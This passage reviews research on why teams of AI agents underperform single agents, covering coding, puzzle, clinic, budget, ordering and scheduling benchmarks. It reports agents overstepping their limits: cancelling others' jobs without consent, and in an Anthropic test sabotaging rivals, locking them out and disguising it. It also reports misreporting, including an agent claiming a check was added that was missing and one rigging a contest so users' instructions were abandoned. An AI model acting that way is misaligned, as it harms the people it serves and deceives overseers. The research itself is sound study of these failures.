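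CooperBench uses real code, but under unusually unforgiving conditions. The researchers deliberately chose features that affect the same parts of a library, whereas two random changes to a large codebase would often be unrelated. The agents also never see the merged code. Two human programmers would normally notice a conflict when they combined their work, fix it, and run the tests again. Khatua and colleagues contrast their result with human teams, which they say usually get more done with more people, but they didn't have pairs of people attempt the same tasks under the same restrictions. We therefore don't know how much people would lose if they couldn't see the merged code either.

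The gap in these experiments appears across tasks and is not mainly caused by turn limits or grading. Its exact size depends on the experimental setup, so a 45% loss on CooperBench does not mean that a company would see the same loss from adding a second coding agent.

### Where more agents helped

Kim and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) compared 260 configurations and found large gains and large losses, including the 80.8% gain on financial analysis and the 70% loss on Minecraft planning mentioned earlier.

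Their measure of error amplification makes the two results easier to compare. If we treat the scores as success rates, the financial team failed 37% of the time and the single agent 65%, a ratio of 0.57. On the Minecraft task, the team failed 83% of the time and the single agent 43%, a ratio of 1.9. These ratios are not comparable with the trace-level error amplification factor of 17.2 that Kim and colleagues report for teams without communication.

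*TeamBench* (May 2026) is a benchmark that gives each agent in a team a separate role and an isolated workspace. Of the 13 models tested, many with low solo scores did better in a team. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20.0 percentage points, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 16.7 and GPT-5.4 gained 15.6. Models with higher solo scores gained little or did worse. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest in both settings, went from 35.6% alone to 37.8% in a team, while GPT-5.4 Mini lost 4.4 points. *TeamBench* suggests that separate roles help an agent that can't plan the whole task by itself, but create new ways to fail when the agent can already do most of it.

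Part of this pattern could be chance. If a model is unlucky in its solo runs, its team score will tend to look like an improvement. The published percentages would fit a set of 90 tasks, which would make Opus 4.7's gain two tasks and GPT-5.4 Mini's loss four. Oddly, GPT-5.4 is among the models with low solo scores, while its smaller version is among the stronger ones. But a 20-point gain would be 18 tasks, which is probably too many for luck alone to explain. Most models also gained from a second agent on MECoBench, another benchmark.

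The largest difference in favour of coordination comes from a comparison that Anthropic published in August 2026. A group of agents that coordinated their search for software flaws found 266, while agents that worked independently found 21. However, the coordinating group used more tokens and searched more widely. Coordination seems to have helped with that wider search, but the cost per flaw was similar when both groups searched the same code.

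This comparison also has a different baseline from the others. Both groups contained several agents, so it shows what coordination adds to a group, but not whether a group is better than one agent with the same total budget.

### What separates the gains from the losses

Tasks with small and large losses differ most clearly in whether the agents' results have to fit together. In a search for software flaws, each flaw is useful by itself. If one agent overlooks a flaw or reports one that another agent has already found, the group wastes some effort but keeps its other findings. In financial analysis, an orchestrator can likewise combine what several agents found in different documents. On CooperBench, one incompatible change can make the whole task fail even if each agent wrote good code for its own feature. In a maze, a misunderstanding about one square can send both agents into a wall.

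The loss also depends on whether the parts of a task rely on one another. Agents can read ten company reports at the same time because no report depends on another. The steps of a Minecraft plan must be done in order, so splitting up the task saves little time and adds a chance of error at every hand-off. Results across the three levels of *SILO-BENCH* fit this pattern, with the largest losses on problems where any agent may need data from any other.

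*TeamBench* and the 45% threshold that Kim and colleagues found suggest that a team also needs room to improve on the single agent. But a low solo score doesn't guarantee a gain. On CooperBench, where paired agents work on overlapping code without seeing each other's changes, MiniMax-M2 solved only 36% of the tasks alone and still lost 61% of that score when it worked in pairs.

Two teams with the same task and the same model can get very different results, as the three ways of running Opus 4.6 show, so the type of task is only a rough guide to how much agents lose by working together. A software company might reasonably have ten agents look for bugs in ten separate modules, and have a single agent repair a function that all ten modules use. If it wants two agents to share that repair, it would need to test them in the arrangement it plans to use.

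## Why do agents that succeed alone fail together?

If a model can solve a maze alone from two half-maps but fails when a copy of itself holds one of them, it can evidently do the reasoning, so something must go wrong in the exchange between the copies. To find out what, researchers have read transcripts of failed runs and changed the conversation to see whether the score changes. Their results bear on whether the agents lack a skill that joint work requires, or have the skill but rarely use it unless told to.

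### Four ways for a conversation to break down

Suppose two agents have to book a one-hour meeting for three people. The first agent can see Ana's and Ben's calendars, which show that both people are free at 11 and at 3. The second can see Chloe's calendar and the bookings for the only meeting room. Chloe is free at the same times, but the room is free at 3 and not at 11.

The first agent writes that Ana and Ben can meet at 11 and that the room is free all morning. It knows nothing about the room, and neither agent's information supports the claim. It could have asked when the room was free, but neither agent asks the other anything. Neither agent lists all the free hours together, which would have shown that only 3 o'clock works. The second agent replies that 11 is fine without checking the room bookings, which only it can see, so three people turn up at 11 and have no room.

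Sun and colleagues found these four faults in the pairs of agents that failed, and describe them as stages of a conversation: grounding, querying, integration and re-derivation. They use "grounding" more narrowly than Clark and Brennan do, to mean that every claim can be traced to information one of the agents has.

To identify the faults, the researchers had GPT-4o mini describe what went wrong in 700 failed conversations, without giving it any failure types to choose from. A program sorted the descriptions into 16 clusters, and the researchers assigned each to a stage. The faults therefore come from the transcripts, but the four-stage order comes largely from existing theories of human conversation.

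An automated judge then looked for each fault in about 17,600 same-model conversations (11 models, 32 tasks and 50 runs of each task per model). Every fault was more common in failures than in successes. The faults also tended to occur together. Of the failed conversations, 67% had at least two faults and 22% had all four. In 14%, the only fault was that nobody asked for a specific fact. Another 13% had none of the four, so these faults don't explain every failure.

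The real examples are harder to classify than the invented one. In one, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to plan a route through a street map. The second copy wrote out a "combined" map before the first had described its half, and it swapped the rows and columns of its own walls. The first copy corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, so the pair planned around walls that did not exist. Sun and colleagues count this as an invented claim, but it came from the same kind of coordinate mix-up as the grok-3 failure.

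In a logic puzzle, two copies of GPT-4o mini took turns announcing clues but never asked each other for any, and they got one of twelve details right. Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended a maze after four messages, when they had agreed on only one move. In another maze, a DeepSeek copy drew a combined map with a wall at one square, listed that square as open in the text below the map, and ended the conversation before its partner could object.

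Four experts checked the judge on 100 conversations, half of them failures. The judge's agreement with the experts' majority view, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.71 for unsupported claims, 0.67 for questions, 0.73 for combining information and 0.51 for recomputing the answer. The experts often disagreed with each other about unsupported claims (kappa 0.40), because it is hard to spot every invented detail in a long transcript. The labels are reliable enough to compare thousands of conversations, but not to diagnose a single one with confidence.

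Sun and colleagues also claim that features of the agents' conversation, such as message length and how often the agents agree, can predict the gap. Their statistical model explained a little under half of the variation in the gap on tasks that weren't used to fit it. But its inputs also included the AI model and the type of task, so this result doesn't show how well the conversation features alone can predict the gap.

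### What four added instructions changed

A fault that appears in most failures may be a symptom. Two agents that have already lost their place in a maze might stop asking questions because they are lost. Sun and colleagues therefore tested whether preventing the faults would raise the score, by adding four clauses to both agents' instructions:

- **Sources.** An agent must say where each number, position or similar claim comes from, whether its own information or a particular message from its partner.
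- **Questions.** In its second message, an agent must ask its partner for a specific fact.
- **Summary.** Before proposing an answer, an agent must set out the facts from both sides and what follows from them.
- **Recomputation.** Before either agent ends the conversation, the other must show that it has worked through the answer again. "I agree" is not enough.

With all four clauses, pairs recovered 38% of the gap (95% confidence interval roughly 24–52%). Sun and colleagues then left out one clause at a time, and the table shows how much of the gap the pairs recovered in each case. The relational tasks ask about links between items, as in a family tree.

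| Clauses in the instructions | Spatial | Relational | Constraint puzzles | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 27% | 41% | 53% | 38% |
| Without sources | 37% | −2% | 46% | 28% |
| Without questions | 12% | 18% | 28% | 18% |
| Without summary | 30% | 28% | 55% | 36% |
| Without recomputation | 2% | 3% | 29% | 10% |

The recomputation clause probably matters for every type of task, while the importance of the sources and questions clauses may vary. Sun and colleagues conclude that a different clause matters most for each type: recomputation for spatial tasks, sources for relational ones and questions for constraint puzzles. The table only partly supports this. Dropping the recomputation clause also removed nearly all the gain on relational tasks, and on constraint puzzles it reduced the gain about as much as dropping the questions clause did. The intervals are also wide, running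 from 3% to 79% for all four clauses on relational tasks.

The summary clause made surprisingly little difference, given that a missing summary was the best single predictor of the gap. An agent that has to recompute an answer must collect the facts from both sides anyway, so a separate summary may add little.

The size of the improvement is less certain than the 38% figure suggests. In the main results, the pairs' average score rises by 0.079, but in a later comparison of conversation lengths it rises by only 0.037, from 0.402 to 0.439. Sun and colleagues don't explain the difference or name the models they used. Pairs of the 11 models averaged about 0.62 in the main experiment, so the prompt test probably used weaker models. Stronger models might gain less because they have less to recover.

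The clauses also made the agents write more. Conversations averaged 15.9 turns instead of 18.2 but contained 43% more text, and some of the gain may come from that extra computation. The extra computation is unlikely to explain all of the gain, because the results depended on which clause was removed, even with three clauses left each time. Pairs recovered 36% of the gap without the summary clause and 10% without the recomputation clause.

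### Why the first message matters

Some pairs avoid these faults without special instructions because the first message settles what the agents need to agree on. Davidson and colleagues compared opening messages from o3 and GPT-4.1 mini, which can both solve the mazes alone. o3 gave a complete coordinate system and the location of the start, asked for the information it lacked, and proposed the next steps. GPT-4.1 mini explained the symbols on its map but did not say how it would name the squares or clearly define its starting position. In a larger sample of conversations, pairs that established these basics also did better, after adjusting for model family and route length.

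The first agent's message also influences how the second agent replies. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote first, o3 copied part of its format. o3 still suggested a coordinate system, but it no longer tried to establish the whole map and looked for the next good move instead of planning a route. GPT-4.1 mini also adopted o3's conventions when o3 wrote first. This could explain why the pair did better when o3 went first, although the evidence for imitation comes mainly from reading individual transcripts.

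Davidson and colleagues tested the effect of a conversation's opening by swapping models partway through, a method they call relay inference. In one version, o3 and a weaker model exchanged two, four, six or eight messages, and then a second copy of the weaker model took o3's place. In the other, two copies of the weaker model began the conversation, and then o3 replaced one of them. The weaker models were GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

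A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of both weaker models. In it, o3 set the coordinates and the frame of reference, which gave the weaker models a scheme to follow that they seldom set up themselves. The message could not have given away the solution, because o3 had seen only its own half of the map.

The longer the weaker pair had been talking before o3 joined, the less o3 helped. Davidson and colleagues think o3 was probably imitating its partner's style again. But it also inherited the pair's earlier mistakes, so imitation may not be the whole explanation.

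Copies of one model may be especially likely to skip these basics. Davidson and colleagues found that the odds of any disagreement were about 40% lower in same-model pairs than in mixed ones. Sun and colleagues found that mixed pairs asked each other more questions on spatial and relational tasks. Disagreement can be useful if the agents resolve it. In one maze, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected a move that Grok-3 mini had proposed. Grok-3 mini reviewed the known map information and asked whether its partner agreed, and Gemini 2.5 Flash acknowledged its mistake.

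### Messages, promises and expectations in shared code

Each coding agent changes its own copy of the code, so what it says early in a conversation may no longer be true an hour later. Khatua and colleagues ran CooperBench with and without messages between agents to test whether messages help. With an ordinary merge, messages raised the success rate of GPT-5 pairs by 6.5 percentage points, but the advantage disappeared once a program had resolved the remaining merge conflicts. The average success rate across all five models was then 17.1% with messages and 17.6% without, a difference too small to be meaningful. The messages apparently helped agents avoid editing the same lines, but did not help them write code that worked together.

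To find out why, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned a cause to each.

The most common cause, in 42% of the runs, was that an agent wrongly expected what its partner was doing. In one run, an agent said it would rewrite a file and call a function that its partner would supply. The partner said where it would insert its code. Both plans were clear, but the first agent worked as if its partner's code would not be there, and the merged version failed.

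Broken commitments accounted for 32%. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 of a file and later reported the feature complete, but the merged code did not contain the check. The other agent had relied on the promise and couldn't inspect its partner's copy of the code to verify it.

In the remaining 26%, the agents communicated poorly. For example, one agent described a conflict between two approaches and asked which its partner preferred. The partner never replied, and both kept working without a decision.

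These shares correspond to 21, 16 and 13 runs, and choosing a single cause for a long interaction takes judgement, so the ranking could change with a larger sample. The evidence about visible symptoms is firmer, because GPT-5 labelled all the failed runs and human experts agreed with its labels on 48 of the 50 they checked. In a third of the failures, both agents had built the same thing. In another 30%, they had made incompatible design decisions, sometimes in code that merged without conflict.

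A clear message doesn't help much if the partner doesn't change its plan. In one run, an agent warned its partner not to add code that would clash with its own. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part. The merge kept the partner's version, which contained an error, and the tests failed.

### A taxonomy from earlier systems

The puzzle and coding experiments each use one kind of task, but *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) covers seven existing frameworks for building teams of agents, tested on coding, mathematics and general tasks. Cemri and colleagues developed a list of failures from 150 detailed records of runs, with human annotators who agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88). They then used the list to label more than 1,600 records.

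The list has 14 failure modes in three groups:

- **System design** includes agents that ignore the task or their assigned role, repeat steps, or lose the conversation history.
- **Misalignment between agents** covers restarting a conversation, failing to ask for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring a partner's input, and acting against one's own reasoning.
- **Verification** covers stopping too early, checking too little, and checking incorrectly.

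"Misalignment" here means the agents don't fit their work together, not that they have harmful goals. Several failure modes match faults in the puzzle conversations, such as not asking for clarification and not checking an answer properly. But the taxonomy also includes failures, such as a lost conversation history, that a better design might remove without changing how agents talk.

Cemri and colleagues used GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama models, which are several generations old, so the frequency of each failure may well be different now. The published frequencies of individual failure modes have also changed between revisions of the taxonomy. *Maat* (2026), which describes a system for checking what agents hand to one another, omits them for that reason.

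The misalignment label also covers more than misunderstandings between two language models, so a count of failures with that label doesn't measure how often such misunderstandings occur. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) tried to turn records with the label into questions about what a partner knew and how the agent should have responded. They excluded 258 records of mathematics tasks because the "partner" was only a program that ran code and had no beliefs to misjudge. Of the 242 other records they examined, only 39 produced a clear question. The rest were ambiguous or had other problems.

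Cemri and colleagues studied teams that shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep their information private, and finds that some of the 14 failure modes, such as losing a shared history, no longer apply. Failing to ask for clarification becomes a more serious problem, and new failures appear, such as an agent never discovering that another agent could have done part of the job.

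### When only one agent knows the decisive fact

In the puzzles, each agent can usually tell that it lacks half the information. When a group makes a decision and everyone already seems to know enough, a failure can be harder to notice. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment with this kind of task, which psychologists call a hidden profile.

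Groups of four agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investing or buying property. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the wrong option, while the deciding facts were scattered among individual members. In a hiring case, for example, everyone might know that one candidate has more experience, while only one agent knows that she has falsified a reference. The agents discussed the options and then voted, and a group succeeded if the majority chose the better one.

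A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, whichever model it ran on. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in about 85% of 400 runs, but groups running the other models succeeded in only 17–36%. One coin toss for the whole group would have been right half the time, so groups running the other models would have done better to skip the discussion and toss a coin.

A group can lose the decisive fact because the agent that holds it doesn't mention it, or mentions it and then gives way to the others. The success rates don't show how often each happens. Anthropic notes that human groups have the same weakness, since their discussions tend to settle on what everyone already knows.

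Neither too much trust nor too little explains all the failures in these experiments. In the puzzles, agents accepted answers they could have checked. A hidden-profile group needs to give more weight to a lone member whose facts contradict the consensus. Khatua and colleagues suggest that coding agents trust too little because their training has made them wary of claims they can't verify, and they can't see their partner's code. That is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, telling agents to be more sceptical could help a pair in a maze and harm a pair of coding agents.

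### A missing skill or an unused one?

The prompt test is the most direct evidence that agents have some skill they don't normally use. The pairs did better with the added clauses, even though the models were the same and the clauses contained no hints about particular puzzles. The relay experiment also supports this, because the weaker models could work within a coordinate scheme once o3 had set it up.

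Khatua and colleagues also found good coordination in some successful runs. Some pairs divided a file by exact line numbers. In one run, an agent offered two complete ways to split the work, and its partner chose one. Khatua and colleagues call this behaviour unprompted and conclude that agents can coordinate this way but don't do so reliably. However, the agents' instructions asked for exact line ranges, so the offer of two options is better evidence of unprompted coordination.

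Other results suggest that instructions are not enough. About 60% of the gap remained in the prompt test, and rewriting the CooperBench instructions helped only marginally. The results may differ because an agent solving a puzzle can recompute an answer from the messages, while a coding agent can't check code it never sees, whatever its instructions are. Part of the apparent lack of skill may therefore be a lack of access to that code.

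The hidden-profile results are harder to interpret. All the models did almost perfectly alone, but in groups Mythos 5 did far better than the others. It may be more skilled at weighing other agents' evidence, or more inclined to speak up and listen. Anthropic favours the second kind of explanation. It concludes that every model it tested understands in the abstract that a consensus isn't necessarily evidence, but that the models aren't disposed to act on this without prompting. The published results don't include groups that were told to look for unshared facts, which would have tested that claim directly.

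Sun and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion from their own test that the cause must lie in how the agents converse. They argue that adding a few sentences to the prompt could not have fixed a failure of reasoning. But instructions can also improve a single agent's work, as the request to review its answer did for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so when a prompt helps, we can't tell from that alone whether the weakness was in reasoning or in conversation.

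The clauses also tell agents when to ask a question, what to write before proposing an answer and when to refuse one, rather than only reminding them to be careful. The prompt test therefore shows that these agents can follow a sound procedure for working together. They often don't come up with one themselves, and the test doesn't show that they could.

Both agents in the test received the same clauses. If only one agent had them, it could still ask questions and recompute answers, but its partner might ignore the questions or end the conversation first. Sun and colleagues did not test this case, so the 38% may not carry over to agents that different developers have configured.

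## What happens when each agent serves a different person?

When each agent serves a different person, the group usually gets less done than one agent acting for everyone. Teams in these experiments left computing jobs unfinished, booked urgent patients too late and placed group orders that ignored what someone had asked for. In one environment, some teams did better when their agents couldn't message each other.

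Most of the evidence comes from a study that Paliskara and colleagues published in October 2026. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios across four environments: a shared computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings. A single agent could handle any one request, but the requests competed for a resource that couldn't satisfy them all.

The main comparison is again between a coordinator and a peer team, but now each person has a separate agent. The experiments also include silent teams, whose agents can't message one another.

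### A budget that nobody manages

In the budget environment, between 4 and 16 researchers each leave an agent in charge of their overnight jobs. In one scenario with four researchers, the jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. One researcher has 40 tests that executives will rely on at Monday's launch review, while another writes that her experiment can easily wait until Friday. Anyone who read both messages would know to postpone her experiment.

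Some agent has to act on this quickly, because every job starts automatically within about 25 minutes. If all the agents wait, the jobs compete for the same capacity and can use up the budget before they finish, and only completed work counts toward the score.

Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than Claude Opus 5 in this environment. Its peer teams achieved 12% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for Opus 5, and its coordinator achieved 32%, compared with 64%. Silent teams achieved only 2% with Sonnet 5 and 7% with Opus 5, so messages helped here, but peer teams still fell far short of the coordinator.

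In larger teams, a smaller share of agents ever tried to change a job. With Sonnet 5, the share fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, or fewer than two agents per team on average. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 82% to 25%. Teams scored lower when they started late and, especially, when they used many tokens on jobs that never finished. These are associations, but they fit the simple explanation that each user asked for their own jobs to run and nobody asked any agent to decide for the group.

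Other agents were too willing to act. The system let any agent cancel any job, and agents running GPT-5.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max stopped or cut back other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. (Sonnet 5 also judged whether there was consent, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against human ones.) Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, presumably because cancelling one job frees tokens for another. But a group score doesn't record whether the owner of the cancelled job objects.

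The merge queue has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Four people each want a code change in the next release, but every change needs time on one or two shared test machines. In the hardest scenario, the changes need 130 minutes of testing and the release closes after 105. One change fixes a security hole, and another mainly corrects how some examples look in the documentation.

Across three such scenarios, Opus 5 teams merged changes worth 81% of the value of the best feasible plan, and the coordinator merged changes worth 92%. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 93%. In pairs of merged changes, the coordinator merged the more valuable one first 97–100% of the time, while teams did so 19–49% of the time, compared with about 50% for a random order.

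### Urgent patients at a full clinic

In the clinic environment, urgent patients call a clinic that has no free appointments. To get one of them seen in time, an agent has to move a routine appointment and then find the displaced patient a new one. The run counts as a success for the urgent patient only if both happen. Each caller has a separate agent, so the teams have 17 to 52 members.

In half of the scenarios, the patient explains everything in one call, while in the rest the facts arrive over two to five calls. For example, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin calls to postpone next week's blood test. Later that morning, his daughter calls a different agent about her inhaler and mentions that her father has just started an antibiotic. The clinic advises testing him on the day he starts any drug that interacts with warfarin, but nothing in his own call shows that he needs to come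 in.

| Model | Scattered facts, coordinator | Scattered facts, peer team | One call, coordinator | One call, peer team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% | 83.3% | 71.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% | 88.7% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.6% | 56.9% | 96.8% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.2% | 44.9% | 89.9% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 76.3% | 67.9% | 92.1% | 82.5% |

For the two GPT-5.6 models, nearly all of the gap comes from scattering the facts. Opus 5 has a gap of 12 to 14 points whether or not the facts are scattered, so missing information can't be its main problem. In 80% of the cases where its teams missed a patient whose facts were scattered, at least one agent had learned all the relevant facts by the end of the run. The agents often booked the patient on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5's teams had more trouble bringing the facts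 together, and at least one agent had learned them all in only 47% of such cases. Its agents mostly offered these patients an alternative, such as a place on the waiting list or advice on looking after themselves.

The size of these gaps warrants some caution. While developing the scenarios, Paliskara and colleagues screened them so that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed about 80% of the time. This helps separate the difficulty of coordinating from the difficulty of the medicine, but it also means they chose the scenarios partly because a coordinator did well on them.

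Silent teams did surprisingly well at the clinic, matching or beating talking teams for every model except GPT-5.6 Terra. On the runs that both kinds of team completed, silent Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time and talking ones 69.5%. For Qwen3.8-max, the figures were 80.9% and 76.5%. Silent Terra teams scored 63.4% against 66.6% for talking ones, but silence may have little to do with that gap. Some Terra agents stopped replying, and at least 63 urgent patients called back and got no answer, which could account for most of the difference.

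Agents in a silent team could still share information, because they could all read the notes on a patient's record and see new bookings immediately. The agent that spoke to the daughter could write the antibiotic on her father's record, where any agent that opened the record would see it. A message, by contrast, reaches only its recipient, who may be busy with another caller. In this simulation, sending a message also ends the sender's turn, so an agent that consults a colleague before booking leaves its patient waiting. Either difference might explain the result, but the experiment doesn't separate them. When facts were scattered, silent teams still did worse than the coordinator for every model except Qwen3.8-max.

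### Group orders and messages that arrive too late

In the fourth environment, 4, 8 or 16 agents, each serving a different person, place one food order or book one trip together. One person has a specific request, and the run succeeds only if the final order honours it. In one scenario, four colleagues have $92 for dinner. One has coeliac disease and has written a note asking the others not to buy special gluten-free dishes for him, because two ordinary side dishes without gluten are enough.

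With Opus 5, coordinators honoured the request in 88% of runs and peer teams in 44%. With Sonnet 5, the rates were 75% and 37%. Coordinators also did better than peer teams in the nine scenarios where the request concerned safety, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. Silent teams rarely honoured the request.

The talking teams seldom failed because an agent didn't pass on the request. In 94–99% of runs that ended with an order or booking, the agent that placed it had been sent the request or already knew it. But only 47–67% of these runs had the request in that agent's context when it placed the order or booking. An agent receives new messages only when its current turn ends, so it can place an order while the message is still waiting.

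Late messages are only part of the problem, because even when the request was in context, teams honoured it just 56–68% of the time, compared with 19–36% when it wasn't.

The agents also undid each other's work. In 65–77% of runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the request, such as removing a dish someone had asked for. In one run, Sonnet 5 agents made 519 such changes. In 58% of Opus 5 runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 runs, agents also made claims about people that their information didn't support. Opus 5 judged these claims, again without a human check.

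Paliskara and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that these behaviours explain why the teams did badly. In 45% of the Opus 5 runs with a harmful change, the agents corrected the order before placing it. Some of the unsupported claims came after the order, when they could no longer affect it. If we count only claims made before the order, the shares fall to 41% for Opus 5 and 39% for Sonnet 5.

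### Remedies, and who could apply them

Paliskara and colleagues found a remedy for each environment, but none that worked everywhere.

For the shared budget, the researchers added a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own that decides how to divide the tokens. Every version of the lead raised the score, by 13 to 57 percentage points of the optimum. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers warned the lead against dividing the budget equally but only asked the coordinator to do its best for everyone. The evidence is also weaker for Sonnet 5, because provider errors forced the researchers to discard 121 of its 200 four-person runs in one of the arrangements with a lead.

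A lead without good instructions can make a team perform worse. In the hardest merge-queue scenario, adding one reduced the Opus 5 team's score from 65% to 38% and the Sonnet 5 team's from 55% to 44%. The scores rose to 95% and 96% when the lead and all the agents knew the release manager's order of priority and the lead dropped the last change at the start. But Opus 5 agents that knew the order reached 97% without a lead. For Opus 5, knowing the order seems to have helped more than having a lead. The researchers ran these versions only about five times per scenario. The coordinator didn't know the release manager's order either.

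At the clinic, explicit procedures worked best. The three extra instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success from 70.5% to 95.3% and the Sonnet 5 team's from 65.3% to 91.8%. They ruled out alternatives to a same-day visit, and told agents to act on what relatives said and to book before ending the call.

For group orders, Paliskara and colleagues changed the ordering system so that an agent could not check out while it had unread messages, then repeated runs that had failed. With this check, 73.1% of the Opus 5 runs and 62.3% of the Sonnet 5 runs honoured the request. When repeated without the check, 45.5% of the Opus 5 runs and 30.3% of the Sonnet 5 runs did. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference.

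Written house rules helped, but not enough. When the researchers told agents to consult everybody before ordering and to leave other people's items alone, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 58% of runs, up from 44%, but agents still made harmful changes in 73% of runs. More than 90% of the harmful changes to other people's items came before the owner's agent had sent any message. Written rules can't force an agent to wait, as the unread-message check does.

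*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) supports the idea that agents need either enough discussion before they act or a good rule. It uses a classic computing problem in which five diners sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A diner needs both adjacent forks to eat, so if everyone picks up one and waits for the other, nobody can eat. Agents running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got stuck in 90% of runs without messages and in 87% with one round of messages before each move. With three rounds, they never got stuck in 20 runs. They also never got stuck, even without messages, when a rule told every second diner to reach for the other fork first. These are small samples from one older model, but one round apparently wasn't enough for the agents to settle who should go first.

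All of these remedies need someone with the authority to apply them. A lead that divides a budget will sometimes give a person nothing, and that person has to accept the decision. A research group can require its members to accept it, but rival companies that share a supplier probably wouldn't agree to that. Procedures need someone who can instruct every agent, and a clinic can instruct its own agents but not a patient's assistant.

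The check on unread messages is easier to apply, because the owner of an ordering platform can enforce it even on agents built by others. But if several agents make an arrangement by email and then book separately, they share no checkout where the check could stop them. A user can tell their own agent to read everything before it commits, but another agent may still commit first. Paliskara and colleagues acknowledge that a team lead may not be available in a system that nobody designed.

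### Agents with incompatible instructions

The scenarios in *Worse Together* leave room for compromise. In August 2026, Anthropic tested a case with much less room. Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

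Every model soon treated the other agents' work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. The agents interfered with each other's programs and access to the server, and some disguised what they were doing. Nobody had told them to fight, but each had an instruction it could carry out only if the others failed, and enough control over the server to interfere with their work.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

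- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Withdrawal:** all but one agent gave up.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- **Unsettled:** the conflict was still going when the time ran out.

With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview settled within two hours. In many of the successful runs, agents apologised in written notes, cleaned up the damage and asked a human to decide.

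Mythos 5 was less peaceful than the 98% suggests. In some runs with the two Mythos models, one agent won by force before restoring the others' access and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and that they can take forceful action more quickly.

A truce can also leave a user worse off. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed, without any user's approval, to hold a performance contest between the languages. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. When Rust won, the other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their own users' instructions.

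This experiment doesn't measure a collaboration gap, because no outcome could satisfy all three instructions and there was no coordinator to compare with. A single agent given all three would presumably have noticed the contradiction and asked which language to use. The agents also had unusually broad control over a shared server. Anthropic designed the test after seeing similar behaviour in a real deployment, but the test doesn't measure how often such conflicts occur.

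### What an agent has to reveal

In the group orders, the coordinator could read everyone's notes, including those about their health. Colleagues might accept that for a dinner order, but people who don't know each other may prefer to share that information only with their own agents. Their agents then have to decide how much to tell the others.

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied this trade-off in meeting scheduling. Five agents, running on a mix of models, each manage a private calendar. Together they schedule five meetings, each involving three of the agents. Most calendars are already crowded. Some appointments can't move, and moving any of the others carries a penalty that only the owner's agent knows.

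The researchers compare the result with the lowest-cost schedule possible and check whether the extra costs fall evenly on the participants. To measure leakage, they ask each agent after every meeting how its beliefs about the other calendars have changed, and count only changes towards the truth. They treat this measure as a lower bound, because a separate model that read the messages found more leakage.

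The table shows four of the seven models on tasks where some appointments cost more to move than others. Lower numbers are better in the last three columns.

| Model | Meetings scheduled | Avoidable cost | Unevenness of the burden | Information leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 0.38 | 0.96 | 15.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 0.43 | 0.91 | 12.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.24 | 0.63 | 3.5 |
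| GPT-5.4 Mini | 77% | 1.49 | 1.38 | 4.6 |

GPT-5.4 Mini leaked little, but it had the highest avoidable cost and the most uneven burden of all seven models. It shared its availability at least as often as the other models did, but mentioned its own costs or constraints only 6.3% of the time, compared with 29.2% for the others. Its partners could find a slot that worked but couldn't tell whose appointments would be costly to move.

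The instructions may have contributed to this. They forbade agents from sharing their exact costs but let them say in general terms that a slot was difficult, and GPT-5.4 Mini may have applied the ban too broadly. An agent can say that Tuesday morning would be hard to change without revealing that its user has a medical appointment. In these runs, no agent revealed the private reason for an appointment.

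Llama 4 Maverick leaked even less and spread the burden most evenly, so Zou and colleagues conclude that privacy itself isn't the problem. But Llama is a weaker counterexample than it looks in the table, because avoidable cost counts only scheduled meetings, and Llama failed to schedule 23% of its meetings. In cases where every meeting was scheduled, Llama had some avoidable cost 41.9% of the time and GPT-5.4 Mini 42.1%, although Llama's average was much lower.

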